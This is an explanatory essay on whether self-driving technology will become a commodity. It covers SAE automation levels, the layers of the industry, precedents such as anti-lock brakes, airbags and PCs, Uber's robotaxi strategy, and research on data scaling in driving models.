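# Will self-driving technology become a commodity, and should large firms still build their own?

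## What would it mean for self-driving to become a commodity?

A self-driving system lets a car steer, brake and accelerate for itself, using sensors that observe the road, a computer in the car, and software that decides what to do next. Carmakers have sold partial versions for years, and a few companies now run cars with nobody at the wheel. It is unclear who will end up making the technology and who will profit from it. Some analysts and executives expect it to become a commodity, meaning a product that several sellers offer at similar quality, so that buyers choose mainly on price and can switch sellers. If they are right, a carmaker that spends heavily on its own system will gain little lasting advantage. Waymo (a sister company of Google), Tesla and Rivian (an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs) are betting otherwise and build most of the system themselves.

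People on the two sides often talk past each other, partly because "self-driving" covers some very different products.

### Who is driving?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5 according to what the human has to do. How well the car drives affects the level only indirectly.

Driver assistance, or Level 2, steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A commuter's car might follow the navigation route to the office, stopping at lights and changing lanes, while the commuter watches the road. Mercedes-Benz is bringing such a system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, to the United States. DeMattia writes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that it can drive door to door through a city, as long as the driver keeps hands on the wheel and takes over when necessary. A companion feature allows hands off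 the wheel on approved highways. In both cases the human is the driver, and under SAE (2022) this is true even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

With conditional automation, or Level 3, the system drives under set conditions and the human may look away, but must take over when asked. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes this as "System Drives, You Must Be Available To Take Over Upon Request". A typical use is answering email in a motorway traffic jam. BMW sold Level 3 as a €6,000 option on its 7 Series from March 2024. It worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

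A driverless, or Level 4, system needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. One example is a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, who are no more responsible for the driving than bus passengers are. A fully driverless robotaxi service had just launched on the Las Vegas Strip when Walford (2026) surveyed the industry in December in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. A Level 5 system would need no human driver on any road or in any conditions, and nobody sells one.

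The law is still settling who pays after a crash, which is a separate question from who is driving. A draft Chinese traffic law would make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is active (Huang, 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*). China has also issued a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, in force from 1 July 2027. It requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and carmakers may not sell one that fails, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026, *L3强制国标来了，每次“脱手”将由厂商买单？*). A carmaker buying a Level 3 system under such a liability law would have to consider more than the price, because it would be liable for what the system does.

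It would be natural to read the levels as a ladder that products climb. Recent history doesn't fit that. BMW dropped its Level 3 option from the 2026 7 Series, and its research chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make the feature profitable, S&P Global (2026) reports. Mercedes shelved its own Level 3 system, which worked only on motorways and at up to 95 km/h, and offered the Level 2 system described above in its place, as electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) recounts. The replacement has the lower number and drives in many more places. What Mercedes withdrew was a promise: that for certain stretches the customer could stop paying attention. (Level 3 is not dead. Volkswagen started testing a system in the Chinese city of Hefei in October 2026 and aims to deliver cars with it in 2027, according to Lambert (2026),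 in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.)

The question of whether self-driving will become a commodity needs separate answers for driver assistance and driverless systems. In a supervised car, the human catches the system's mistakes, so a carmaker might reasonably treat two decent systems as interchangeable. Without a human supervisor, a small difference in error rates could decide whether a service can run at all.

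### The layers of the business

The business also divides by what each firm contributes. The bottom layer is the sensors, which measure the car's surroundings. The new Mercedes system uses ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, according to *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026). Some other cars add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The sensors send raw data to an onboard computer, which in the Mercedes can perform up to 254 trillion operations a second. The driving software runs on that computer. It identifies the objects around the car, predicts where they will go and plans a path between them. The last layer is the car itself, including its brakes, steering and battery, along with the factory that builds it and the warranty that covers it.

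A private car needs only these layers, but a robotaxi needs two more. The first is running the fleet, which means charging and cleaning the cars and staffing a remote centre that helps when one gets stuck. The second is the demand network, the app and customer base that supply the cars with ride requests, such as Uber's.

One firm can own every layer, which is full vertical integration, or different firms can own different layers. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes a robotaxi plan in which Mercedes makes the car, the chip company Nvidia provides the computing platform and the driving software, and Uber's network brings the riders.

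Makers of sensors and computers incur a cost for every unit, while driving software is extremely expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy into another car. The consultancy McKinsey, in figures from the early 2020s, put the components of an advanced driver-assistance system with lidar at roughly $1,500 to $2,000 per car. For Level 3 and 4 systems, McKinsey's *Autonomous driving's future* estimated $5,000 or more per car in extra hardware and software licences during the early rollout, plus more than $1 billion to develop and validate the system.

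### Four tests, and a part that mostly passes them

"Commodity" can be a loose insult for anything that has become ordinary. To be of use in an argument it needs tests that an outsider can check:

1. Do several independent firms sell the product?
2. Is the quality similar enough that most buyers don't mind whose they get?
3. Have both the price and the sellers' profit margins fallen?
4. Can a buyer change seller cheaply?

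The third test includes margins as well as prices because lower production costs can reduce a product's price without reducing the seller's margin.

Anti-lock brakes are a useful comparison. When a wheel locks under hard braking, the tyre slides and the car stops responding to the steering. In an anti-lock system, sensors track the speed of each wheel, a small computer detects when one is about to lock, and a valve unit rapidly releases and reapplies the pressure on that wheel's brake. Mercedes developed a production version with the supplier Bosch and offered it from December 1978 as an option on the S-Class, for an extra 2,217.60 Deutschmarks, according to Zwischengas. By 1984 it was standard on Mercedes cars. Bosch says about six million vehicles had its anti-lock systems by 1990, and carmakers later pledged to make anti-lock brakes standard on all passenger cars from mid-2004.

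Anti-lock brakes have enough sellers to count as a commodity, but only narrowly. Bosch had installed over 150 million units by 2007 (*ABS for Low Price Vehicles*, 2007). Its rival Continental, whose brake business now trades as Aumovio, put its own total at 500 million electronic brake systems by autumn 2025 (AUMOVIO, *Celebrating 500 million electronic brake systems*, 2025). Only a handful of firms are this large, but that is enough for a carmaker to get competing bids.

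It is harder to document that anti-lock units from different firms are similar in quality, but the case is fairly strong. The job is narrow, everybody agrees on what success looks like, and few car buyers could name the firm that made their unit. Regulation also set a floor in the United States, where NHTSA required electronic stability control on all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and it needs anti-lock hardware to work.

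The best price evidence comes from teardowns, in which engineers working for NHTSA took cars apart, priced the anti-lock components, and multiplied the total by a standard factor of 1.51 to estimate the price to consumers. Simons (2024) compiles the results in 2019 dollars in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*. A four-wheel system cost about $849 in cars from 1989–90, $754 in 1992–94 and $473 in 2004–06, a fall of 44 percent in about fifteen years. Its weight fell from 35 pounds to 11.

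Simons also fits a learning curve, a standard way of describing how costs fall with experience. If *V* is the total number of units that the industry has ever built, the cost of a unit is

C(V) = C₀ × (V / V₀)^b, with b = ln(0.87) / ln(2) ≈ −0.20

where C₀ is the cost at some reference total V₀. In words, each doubling of cumulative production takes 13 percent off the cost. Halving the cost takes about five doublings, say from one million units to 32 million. Early doublings come quickly and later ones take years, so the curve flattens: the modelled cost in 2019 was still $402, only 15 percent below the figure from the mid-2000s.

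None of this shows what Bosch or Continental earned. The 1.51 multiplier is the same in every year, so the estimates would be identical whether or not supplier margins had collapsed. The closest thing to evidence on margins is an antitrust case. In 2018 the European Commission imposed fines totalling €75 million over two braking-system cartels in which Bosch, Continental and a third supplier, TRW, had exchanged sensitive information, including on prices, EUbusiness reports. One of the cartels, between Bosch and Continental, concerned electronic braking. The collusion is probably a sign both that competition was squeezing the sellers, who would otherwise have had little reason to collude, and that a market with so few sellers can protect its margins for a while.

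There is even less evidence on switching suppliers. Engineers have to tune a brake unit to a particular car, so switching in the middle of a model's life is awkward, but a carmaker can ask for new bids when it designs the next model. Switching then still costs something, though little compared with replacing a factory.

Anti-lock brakes, which most people would call a commodity, clearly pass the test on falling prices, pass the test on sellers only if "several" is read generously, and leave real doubt about margins. They also took a long time to reach this point. *ABS for Low Price Vehicles* puts the share of new cars in Brazil with anti-lock brakes at about 14 percent in 2006, 28 years after they became an option on the S-Class, and attributes this mainly to cost. Requiring driving systems to pass every test clearly would hold them to a standard that anti-lock brakes do not meet.

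### Three claims that sound alike

Somebody who predicts that self-driving will become a commodity may be making any of these claims:

- The technology will spread to most cars.
- It will earn its makers little.
- A carmaker that builds its own is making a mistake.

People usually offer evidence that the technology is spreading, then draw the other two conclusions without separate evidence. Walford, for instance, reports that Ford aims to offer a hands-free system on an electric pickup priced at $28,350. This is a good sign that driver assistance is moving down from luxury cars, but we can't infer from it how much anyone profits from the system, or whether Ford should make or buy it.

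A technology can spread almost everywhere and still make its owner rich. Windows ended up on the great majority of personal computers, and Microsoft earned very large margins on it for decades because PC makers that wanted to sell to ordinary customers had no good substitute.

Building your own technology can still make sense when it is widely available. Any phone maker can buy a good processor from Qualcomm or MediaTek, but Apple has designed its own since 2010. It would be hard to call this a mistake, because Apple can fit the chip closely to its software and sells enough phones to spread the cost of the design.

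A carmaker can also be wrong to build its own self-driving software even when suppliers make large profits from theirs. If development costs $1 billion, McKinsey's figure, a carmaker that sells 200,000 equipped cars a year for five years spends $1,000 per car. A supplier that puts similar software into ten million cars spends $100 per car. The supplier could charge the carmaker $500 per car, keep most of that as profit, and still cost the carmaker less than building its own.

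### Why one layer can stay profitable when its neighbour does not

PC hardware became a commodity. Dozens of firms assembled near-identical PCs and undercut one another, while Microsoft and Intel sold the two components that were hardest to replace, Windows and the processor. The technology analyst Benedict Evans presents this pattern as a warning to carmakers in *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars*.

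Suppose, using invented numbers, that car buyers will pay $4,000 for hands-free driving, and the sensors and computer cost $1,800 to make. Many firms sell those parts, so competition keeps their price near $1,800, which leaves $2,200. If only one firm has driving software that is good enough, it can charge carmakers nearly the whole $2,200, because they can't sell hands-free driving without it. If five firms have equally good software, they undercut each other until a licence costs very little, and the $2,200 goes to the carmakers. If the carmakers then compete by cutting their own prices, it goes to car buyers. At each step, the money goes to whichever layer has the fewest good substitutes. Cheap sensors are therefore no evidence that driving software will be cheap. They may even make it more lucrative, by leaving more of the $4,000 for the software seller.

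Large factories help keep substitutes out of a layer, but several firms can usually afford one. A network effect, in which the product gets better for each customer as more customers join, is a stronger barrier. Demand networks have this effect because more riders attract more cars, more cars shorten waits, and shorter waits attract more riders. Cameras and radars have no similar effect, since a camera doesn't take better pictures when more people own the same model.

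Whether driving software will become a commodity is disputed. Carmakers can use data from cars on the road to improve the software, then send the improved version back to the cars, a cycle called the data loop. If more data always meant better driving, the firm with the largest fleet would pull steadily ahead. McKinsey expected something close to this, arguing that limited access to fleet data, money and talent would leave only a handful of successful suppliers of complete systems in the West and in China. But the market for anti-lock brakes has about that many suppliers too. Whether a few suppliers behave like Bosch and Continental or like Microsoft depends on how different their products remain, which in turn depends on how much data it takes before more driving stops making a noticeable difference.

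## Why do some people expect every carmaker to have it?

People who expect self-driving technology to reach every carmaker usually rely on the same argument, though they seldom set out all of it:

1. Sensors and computers get cheaper as factories make more of them, but nobody has to buy a particular make because other people did. Hardware has economies of scale and no network effects.
2. Methods and staff move between firms, so no firm keeps a good technique to itself for long.
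3. Extra driving data helps less and less, because there is a limit to how well anything needs to drive.
4. Several suppliers will therefore reach roughly the same standard.
5. Once they do, they will compete on price, and any carmaker will be able to buy a good system cheaply.

The claim about hardware is hard to dispute, and the one about staff is plausible. For example, Bibhrajit Halder, who wrote *Too much proprietary tech could hurt the AV market*, worked on autonomous vehicles at Ford, Caterpillar and Apple before heading a self-driving start-up. People who move between firms like this take unpublished know-how with them.

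Competition may not keep prices low, because a price war can reduce the number of sellers. If each supplier had to spend $500 million a year to keep its software current, however many cars used it, and carmakers fitted such software to ten million cars a year, five equal suppliers would each need $250 per car to break even. Two would need only $100. A supplier that gained a larger share of the market could therefore charge a price that drove the others out of business. Car buyers would benefit for a while, but carmakers might then have two suppliers to choose from instead of five.

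Most of the disagreement, though, is about data.

### How much driving is enough?

In 2017, when several dozen companies were trying to build autonomous cars, Evans asked whether one or two of them could drive out the rest, as had happened in PC and smartphone operating systems. To find out, he looked for network effects in the business.

He found none in the hardware. He expected lidar to go from a $50,000 spinning device to a small solid-state part costing a few hundred dollars or less, and he thought winning that market would give a company no control over the software. He didn't expect apps to matter either. Windows beat the Mac mainly because developers wrote programs for it, but nobody will choose a car by the number of apps it runs. Ride-hailing has obvious network effects, but Evans thought it was largely separable from the driving. A GM car driven by Waymo's software could in principle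 pick up passengers from Lyft's app.

That left maps and driving data. The maps he meant are detailed 3D models of streets, which a firm surveys in advance so that a car doing 65 miles an hour can search for the traffic light in the right place. Every car that drives down a mapped street can also check and correct the map. A firm with 500,000 cars on the road will have fresher maps than a firm with 10,000, and its cars will encounter fewer unexpected situations.

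Driving data shows how people behave on the road, which helps the software predict what a cyclist or an impatient driver will do next. It also makes simulations more realistic. Engineers can replay the same situation with new software in a simulation, which they can't do on a real street. Waymo was reporting about 25,000 real miles a week at the time, and it had simulated a billion miles in 2016.

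Although this favours whoever has the most cars, Evans asked how much data a firm needs. A search engine can keep improving almost indefinitely, but if a car can drive in Naples for a year without meeting a situation it can't handle, there may be little left to improve. He noted that smaller carmakers could pool their maps, whereas BlackBerry and Nokia could never have pooled their users. He also thought advances in machine learning might drastically reduce the data needed.

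A year of driving in Naples is too short a test to show that software is safe. A private car might cover 10,000 miles in that time, while American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Software could pass the Naples test and still kill people several times as often as human drivers do. Hardly anyone would notice if a human were supervising in the car. But the operator of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would find out fairly soon, because the fleet would cover 50 million miles a year. There probably is a ceiling, as Evans supposed, but for a driverless system it must be far above the point at which a passenger stops noticing mistakes. Evans had no measurements of how much each extra mile of data helps, and he was unsure what "worse" autonomy would mean. It might be a slightly higher chance of dying, or only a car that pulls over more often and calls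 a remote support centre.

Evans was clearer that the data benefits the supplier of the driving system, which can't improve the system without it. A carmaker that installs the system therefore helps to improve a product that its rivals can buy too. PC makers were in this position with Windows. Evans thought most carmakers wanted to build their own system because they didn't want to end up like Compaq, once a leading maker of PCs.

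Evans's essay ends with two extreme outcomes. If the network effects are weak, five or ten companies will have a workable system, and carmakers will buy it as a component at about the price of anti-lock brakes, airbags or satnav. At the other extreme, only Waymo gets it working and can impose whatever business model it likes, as Google did on phone makers with Android. Evans didn't choose between them, writing that "we can't really know the answers to these questions now."

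### The commodity that was due in 2021

The investment writer John Rosevear was more confident. In Fox Business' *How to Think About the Race to Self-Driving Cars*, he predicted in early 2017 that driverless technology would become a commodity soon after the first driverless car came to market. His main evidence was a partnership between the parts supplier Delphi, the driver-assistance specialist Mobileye and the chipmaker Intel, which promised a Level 4 system to any carmaker that wanted one by the end of 2019. Rival systems were on the way too. Rosevear expected the technology to become a commodity in "2021 or so", at first in luxury cars and commercial vehicles. He expected most new vehicles in the United States to offer Level 4 within a decade, by early 2027.

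No carmaker was selling driverless cars to the public in 2021. Fewer than 10,000 robotaxis were sold in 2025, and sales might reach about 500,000 in 2035, according to S&P Global's *Mapping Uber robotaxi technology advancements* (2026). Even the 2035 figure is about 3 percent of the roughly 16 million new vehicles Americans buy each year. Uber estimates that robotaxis made 0.1 percent of ride-hailing trips worldwide in early 2026, according to Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026).

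Rosevear was partly right. Established suppliers and chip companies do sell driving systems to carmakers, hands-free driver assistance is moving down from luxury cars to cheaper ones, and Waymo is one of several firms running driverless cars. But he wrongly assumed that a driverless system would follow "the pattern set by many other new automotive technologies". Driver assistance has more or less followed that pattern, but a driverless system has to work without a human to catch its mistakes, and achieving that took much longer than it takes for a sensor or a brake unit to become cheap.

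There is an odd detail in the article. Rosevear thought the closest thing to a pure investment in self-driving was Mobileye, which already supplied nearly all the world's carmakers, and its shares were trading at more than 100 times its earnings. Investors who paid that price were betting on large future profits for a supplier of the very thing that he expected to become a commodity. Either he or they had to be wrong about the margins. (Rosevear owned shares in Ford and General Motors, which would have done well if every established carmaker could buy the technology.)

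### Who profits from something that is easy to copy?

Driving software may turn out to be easy to imitate. *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986), the standard account of who profits in that case, argues that inventors often lose out to the owners of complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and repair services.

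Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, opens with the CAT scanner. The British company EMI, better known for records, developed the scanner and introduced it to the United States in 1973. It was far more complicated than hospitals' usual equipment, and hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was poorly placed to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. The following year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover.

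If driving software is like the scanner, carmakers are in much the same position as General Electric. They own the factories, the dealers and the repair network, while Uber has the ride-hailing customers. But driving software is harder to reverse-engineer than a scanner. A rival who got hold of a trained neural network would still lack the driving data, simulator and test results its makers used to produce it. Teece contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, which is easy to protect, with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that is almost impossible to protect. Driving software probably lies somewhere between them, and it becomes harder to protect as researchers publish more and engineers change jobs.

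Teece also argued that firms in a young industry compete by offering very different designs, and that competition shifts to price only after the market settles on a dominant design, as it did with the Model T and the DC-3 airliner. Forecasts of cheap self-driving tend to leave out this condition. Self-driving hasn't clearly reached that stage, since Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo adds lidar and radar. Sellers can compete on more than price as long as buyers have reason to think one approach may be much safer than another.

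Firms don't have to wait for a neighbouring layer to become cheap, either. The programmer and entrepreneur Joel Spolsky (2002), in *Strategy Letter V*, explained why they often try to make it happen. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. It therefore pays a company to turn its product's complements into commodities. (The essayist Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks that Spolsky probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.)

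A ride-hailing app could earn more from cheap robotaxis even though each ride brings in less, provided that no robotaxi supplier is strong enough to demand a bigger share. If a ride costs $20 and the app keeps 20 percent, it earns $4. If robotaxis bring the fare down to $12 and people take three times as many rides, the app earns $2.40 on each of three rides, or $7.20 in total.

Spolsky's example was the PC. IBM published the details of how its parts fitted together so that other firms would make cheap add-ons. Microsoft avoided giving IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system, so it could sell the same software to Compaq and hundreds of others. Both plans worked, and Microsoft's turned IBM's computer into a commodity.

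One of Spolsky's conclusions should worry carmakers. He thought it was easy for software to turn hardware into a commodity, but "incredibly hard" for hardware to do the same to software. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it would start up normally. Yet he wouldn't switch to a free web browser he otherwise liked, because it lacked a keyboard shortcut he was used to. Changing a car's driving software is harder still, because the carmaker has to fit the new software to the car's sensors, brakes and steering and test everything again.

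### Who wants it to be true?

Uber has the most at stake in this prediction. It tried to build its own self-driving cars, then sold the unit to the start-up Aurora in 2020. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, now argues that autonomy is unlikely to be a winner-takes-all business (Saleem, *Uber CEO Says Tesla Can Either Be A Competitor Or A Partner*). By November 2026 Uber had more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners. The latest was Amazon's Zoox, which built its own software, car and app, then began also taking bookings through Uber in Las Vegas (Singh, 2026, *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*).

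Khosrowshahi's previous job running Expedia, a travel site that sold both flights and hotel rooms, helps explain why he would want so many suppliers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi About Aggregation and Autonomy*, he recalls that flights attracted customers but earned little, because a few big airlines controlled the supply. Expedia made its money on hotels, which were numerous and often small. Uber would presumably like its robotaxi suppliers to be as fragmented as hotels. If Waymo and Tesla instead control the supply as the big airlines did, or bypass Uber with their own apps, Uber could be cut out of the business, the strategist Grayson Brulte told Axios.

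Uber is also paying to bring about the market it predicts. By early 2026 it had agreed to buy at least 20,000 robotaxis from the carmaker Lucid and the software firm Nuro, and another 25,000 that run on Waabi's software. By August the plan had grown to $10 billion for 120,000 robotaxis in 15 cities, according to TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026). Such large orders can keep a weaker supplier in business long enough to become a real competitor. Khosrowshahi also hopes to earn money by charging, cleaning, insuring and financing fleets that other companies own, according to Semafor's *Uber’s $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026). That business would also be bigger if many fleet owners needed these services than if there were only one or two owners who handled the work themselves.

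Chip sellers have a similar interest. Driving software is a complement to the computers that run it, so carmakers will buy more chips if they can get good software cheaply. Spolsky gave the earlier example of Transmeta, a processor maker that hired Linus Torvalds and paid him to work on Linux, a free operating system. Intel's partnership with Delphi and Mobileye fits this logic, as does Nvidia's decision to offer carmakers driving software along with its computers. But a chip company that supplies both can tie them together. A carmaker might then get cheap software but be unable to change chips, which would fail the test of cheap switching.

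George Hotz's company, Comma.ai, sells a device for under $1,000 that adds lane-keeping and better cruise control to an ordinary car. The device uploads video from the road, and when a driver takes over because the car has begun to swerve, Comma can use that moment to improve its software. Software Engineering Daily's *Self-Driving Engineering with George Hotz* suggests that Comma could become the open-source Android of cars, with Tesla as the closed iPhone. Comma would have many more customers if drivers came to expect that any car can have such a system. But the comparison is awkward for anybody hoping for a commodity, because Evans used Android as the example of a single company setting terms for a whole industry, even though its code is open.

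Halder argued in 2019, when most developers were building everything as a package, that interchangeable parts would make autonomous cars cheaper and bring them to market sooner. He had a stake in this too, because a small start-up can sell a part far more easily than a package. But he also listed the advantages of a package, including closer integration of hardware and software and more control over updates.

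The prediction may still be right, and Waymo and Tesla have just as much to gain if investors believe the opposite. So confident statements from any of these companies are weak evidence, and what they buy and sell is more informative.

### Is it an airbag or a PC?

Airbags are an encouraging precedent for expecting every carmaker to have self-driving technology. Carmakers bought them from specialist suppliers, regulators required them, and they spread to nearly every new car without any one supplier dominating the industry. Stability control spread in much the same way. Car buyers rarely know who made either. MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae (2024), in *Revisiting Disruption*, observe that customers became aware of a supplier only when a safety problem made headlines, as with Takata, whose defective airbags led to an enormous recall and then to bankruptcy.

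But an airbag does one job, for a fraction of a second, in a kind of crash that engineers can stage in a laboratory, and it doesn't need regular updates. Driving software works the whole time the car is moving, in situations that nobody can list in advance. Customers can feel whether it brakes smoothly or hesitates at a junction, so they might well care whose software they get. Regulators also required carmakers to fit airbags, which gave suppliers a guaranteed market and a common target, whereas no regulator has required carmakers to make cars drive themselves.

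The PC is a discouraging precedent because its makers lost out to Microsoft and Intel. Jacobides and MacDuffie (2013) write in *How to Drive Value Your Way* that analysts have come to treat the PC industry as a template for how industries evolve.

Carmakers have already tried to apply the template. *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2015) describes the attempt, drawing on interviews at carmakers and suppliers in seven countries, mostly between 1998 and 2003. In the late 1990s Ford, Fiat, Chrysler and others decided that cars should be more like PCs. Suppliers would design and build whole modules, such as the dashboard or the front end, and carmakers would concentrate on what they did best. General Motors spun off its parts business as Delphi in 1999, and Ford followed with Visteon a year later. One consultant's report predicted that the whole industry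 would adopt modules by 2010. But a Toyota executive said in 1999 that competitors who pursued modules would have quality problems.

The carmakers soon began to doubt the strategy. Ford's buyers worried about depending on one module supplier, and Fiat's engineers feared that suppliers would keep their best ideas for other customers. Fiat dropped the strategy by 2001, and Ford disbanded its task force in 2003. They went on outsourcing parts but took back control of the design. This change reached even seats. In 2005 carmakers bought 70 percent of their seats as complete modules. In 2015, for 70 percent of seats, they bought the components separately and hired another supplier to assemble them.

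Through all this, the carmakers kept most of the money. Between 1984 and 2004, their share of the value they and their suppliers captured stayed at 70 to 80 percent or more, while in computers it shifted dramatically to the suppliers. Jacobides and colleagues give several reasons. Each carmaker wrote its own specifications, so no supplier could sell one standard dashboard to all of them and become as dominant as Intel was in processors. Carmakers also certified the car and carried most of the legal liability for defects, which suppliers were happy to leave to them. They controlled the brand and, through their dealers, access to the customer. And because a car model lasted four to six years, they had time to notice a mistake and reverse it.

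Electric cars provided another test, and the carmakers passed that one as well, at least up to 2024. Many analysts expected battery makers to take over the industry as Microsoft and Intel had taken over computing. The four largest battery makers held 77 percent of the world market in 2022, so they looked well placed to do it. MacDuffie and colleagues found that they showed little interest in designing, branding or taking legal responsibility for cars. A market with few sellers doesn't automatically drain the profit from its customers. (Their interviews were overwhelmingly with people in the United States and Europe, which is a real gap in a study of batteries.)

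In 2015 the three researchers expected carmakers to handle driving software just as well, and judged that autonomous vehicles were unlikely to reduce carmakers' share of the value. By 2024 they were more cautious, describing connected, autonomous and shared cars as more open to competition and carmakers as much less able to use their existing skills there. By then, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had admitted that the software in its cars came from 150 different companies and that "we can't even understand it all".

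The old defences look weaker here. A carmaker can specify every part of a dashboard, but it can't write a specification for a neural network that a supplier has trained on data the carmaker has never seen. Software also changes in weeks, so the carmaker has little time to reconsider. In a privately owned car, the carmaker still has the brand, the dealers and the responsibility for certifying the vehicle, so it can buy driver assistance from a supplier without losing control. In a robotaxi, it may have none of these. The passenger books through an app, seldom cares who built the car, and complains to the operator if something goes wrong. A carmaker that only supplies the vehicles would be in a similar position to Compaq.

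## Can a latecomer catch up without a huge fleet?

When Evans asked in 2017 how much driving data a firm needs, he had no measurements to rely on. Researchers have since trained the same software on different amounts of data and measured how much it improves. Their results are fairly encouraging for a latecomer that wants to sell driver assistance. They are much less conclusive for driverless systems, because most of the experiments measure performance in ordinary driving, and a driverless car must also handle rare emergencies.

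### From written rules to learned driving

Driving software used to be a chain of separate programs. If a delivery van had stopped in the lane ahead, the first program, perception, turned the sensor data into a list of objects that included a stationary van 40 metres away. The second, prediction, estimated what each object would do next. The third, planning, chose a path using rules that engineers had written. One rule might be to go round a vehicle that had been still for ten seconds if the next lane was clear. But a van waiting at a red light is also still, so the engineers had to write an exception, and then more for school buses and funeral processions.

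Neural networks replaced the parts of this chain one at a time. Perception came first, since nobody could write down rules for what a pedestrian looks like, and prediction followed. Engineers then replaced the planning rules with imitation learning, which uses recordings of human drivers to train a network to produce the path the human took. Finally, they joined the networks and trained them as a whole, which gives an end-to-end model. The planner in the old chain received only what was on the list, so it couldn't react to a van door starting to open if the list had no entry for that. End-to-end training adjusts every part at once to reduce errors in the final path, so details like this can affect the path.

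The change made a lot of older work obsolete. When Tesla moved its driver assistance on city streets to an end-to-end model, it said that the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. A newcomer no longer has to write those lines, so a firm that spent ten years on them has lost part of its lead. (Its simulators, recordings and test results are still useful.)

Newcomers can also start from a network someone else has trained. A vision-language model, trained on huge numbers of images and texts, can already recognize traffic cones and ambulances to some extent. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) built its driving models on two such networks, Emu3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which anyone can download. Its largest experiments used 64 graphics processors, which even a medium-sized company could rent. Nvidia designed the driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) to use any off-the-shelf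 vision-language model as its core.

End-to-end models save engineers' time but make data more important. A network has to learn from examples how to handle a stopped van, while a written rule works the first time the car encounters one.

### What a tenth of the data costs

In many kinds of machine learning, error falls with more data in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. A common form is

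error = a + b × N^(−c)

*N* is the amount of training data, in hours or video clips. The floor, *a*, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second term is the error that more data can remove. Its size is proportional to *b*, and the exponent *c* determines how quickly it shrinks as *N* grows. A rival with a tenth of the leader's data has the same floor, but its removable error is 10^c times as large.

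| Exponent *c* | Removable error with a tenth of the data | Data needed to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% higher | about a million times as much |
| 0.1 | 26% higher | about 1,000 times as much |
| 0.2 | 58% higher | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | 216% higher | 4 times as much |

A small exponent helps the rival, because the leader's extra data has improved its system so little. It also means that neither firm can improve much by collecting more data, so they have to compete on methods.

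A high floor also helps the rival. Suppose the leader's planned paths are off by 1 metre on average, of which 0.8 metres is the floor, and *c* is 0.2. The rival's error is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.58, or about 1.12 metres. The rival has 58 percent more removable error than the leader, but only 12 percent more total error.

Whether 12 percent matters depends on the type of error. Few drivers would notice a path 12 centimetres further from the one they would have taken, but a driverless fleet with 58 percent more serious crashes than its competitor would be in trouble. The formula can describe both path error and crash rates, but the floor and the exponent may be quite different for each, and researchers have mostly measured path error.

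### What happens when researchers add data

Researchers usually test driving software in one of two ways without putting it on the road. In an open-loop test, the software proposes a path for a recorded drive, and researchers measure how far this is from the path the human driver took. The software's mistakes don't affect what happens next, because the recording continues unchanged. In a closed-loop test, the software controls a simulated car, so if it drifts towards the kerb, it has to continue from there.

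One of the largest studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. The models received a map and a list of objects, predicted how everything would move, and planned a path, so they weren't end-to-end.

Error fell steadily as the researchers increased computing power, model size and data together. But the improvement slowed, and a formula that included a minimum error above zero fitted the results much better than one without. The researchers don't know whether this minimum is real. Some of it may come from the unpredictability of traffic, but it could also come from the limited dataset, overlap between training examples, or the simplified list of objects that the models received.

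The study included closed-loop tests in 30-second simulated scenes. A model failed if it caused a collision or covered much more or less distance than the human driver had. Failures also fell as computing power increased. Because model size and data grew together, the study can't show how a rival would do with the same computing power but a tenth of the data.

One of its findings favours large fleets. For a given amount of computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model would be, and needed far more training examples for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is routine, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

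A latecomer could also learn something from recordings of ordinary traffic, without paying trained drivers to demonstrate. The researchers trained some models only on the movements of other road users, leaving out what Waymo's own car did. A model learned about as much from ten miles of this data as from two or three miles that included the car's own driving. However, all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, and footage from cheap dashboard cameras may be less useful.

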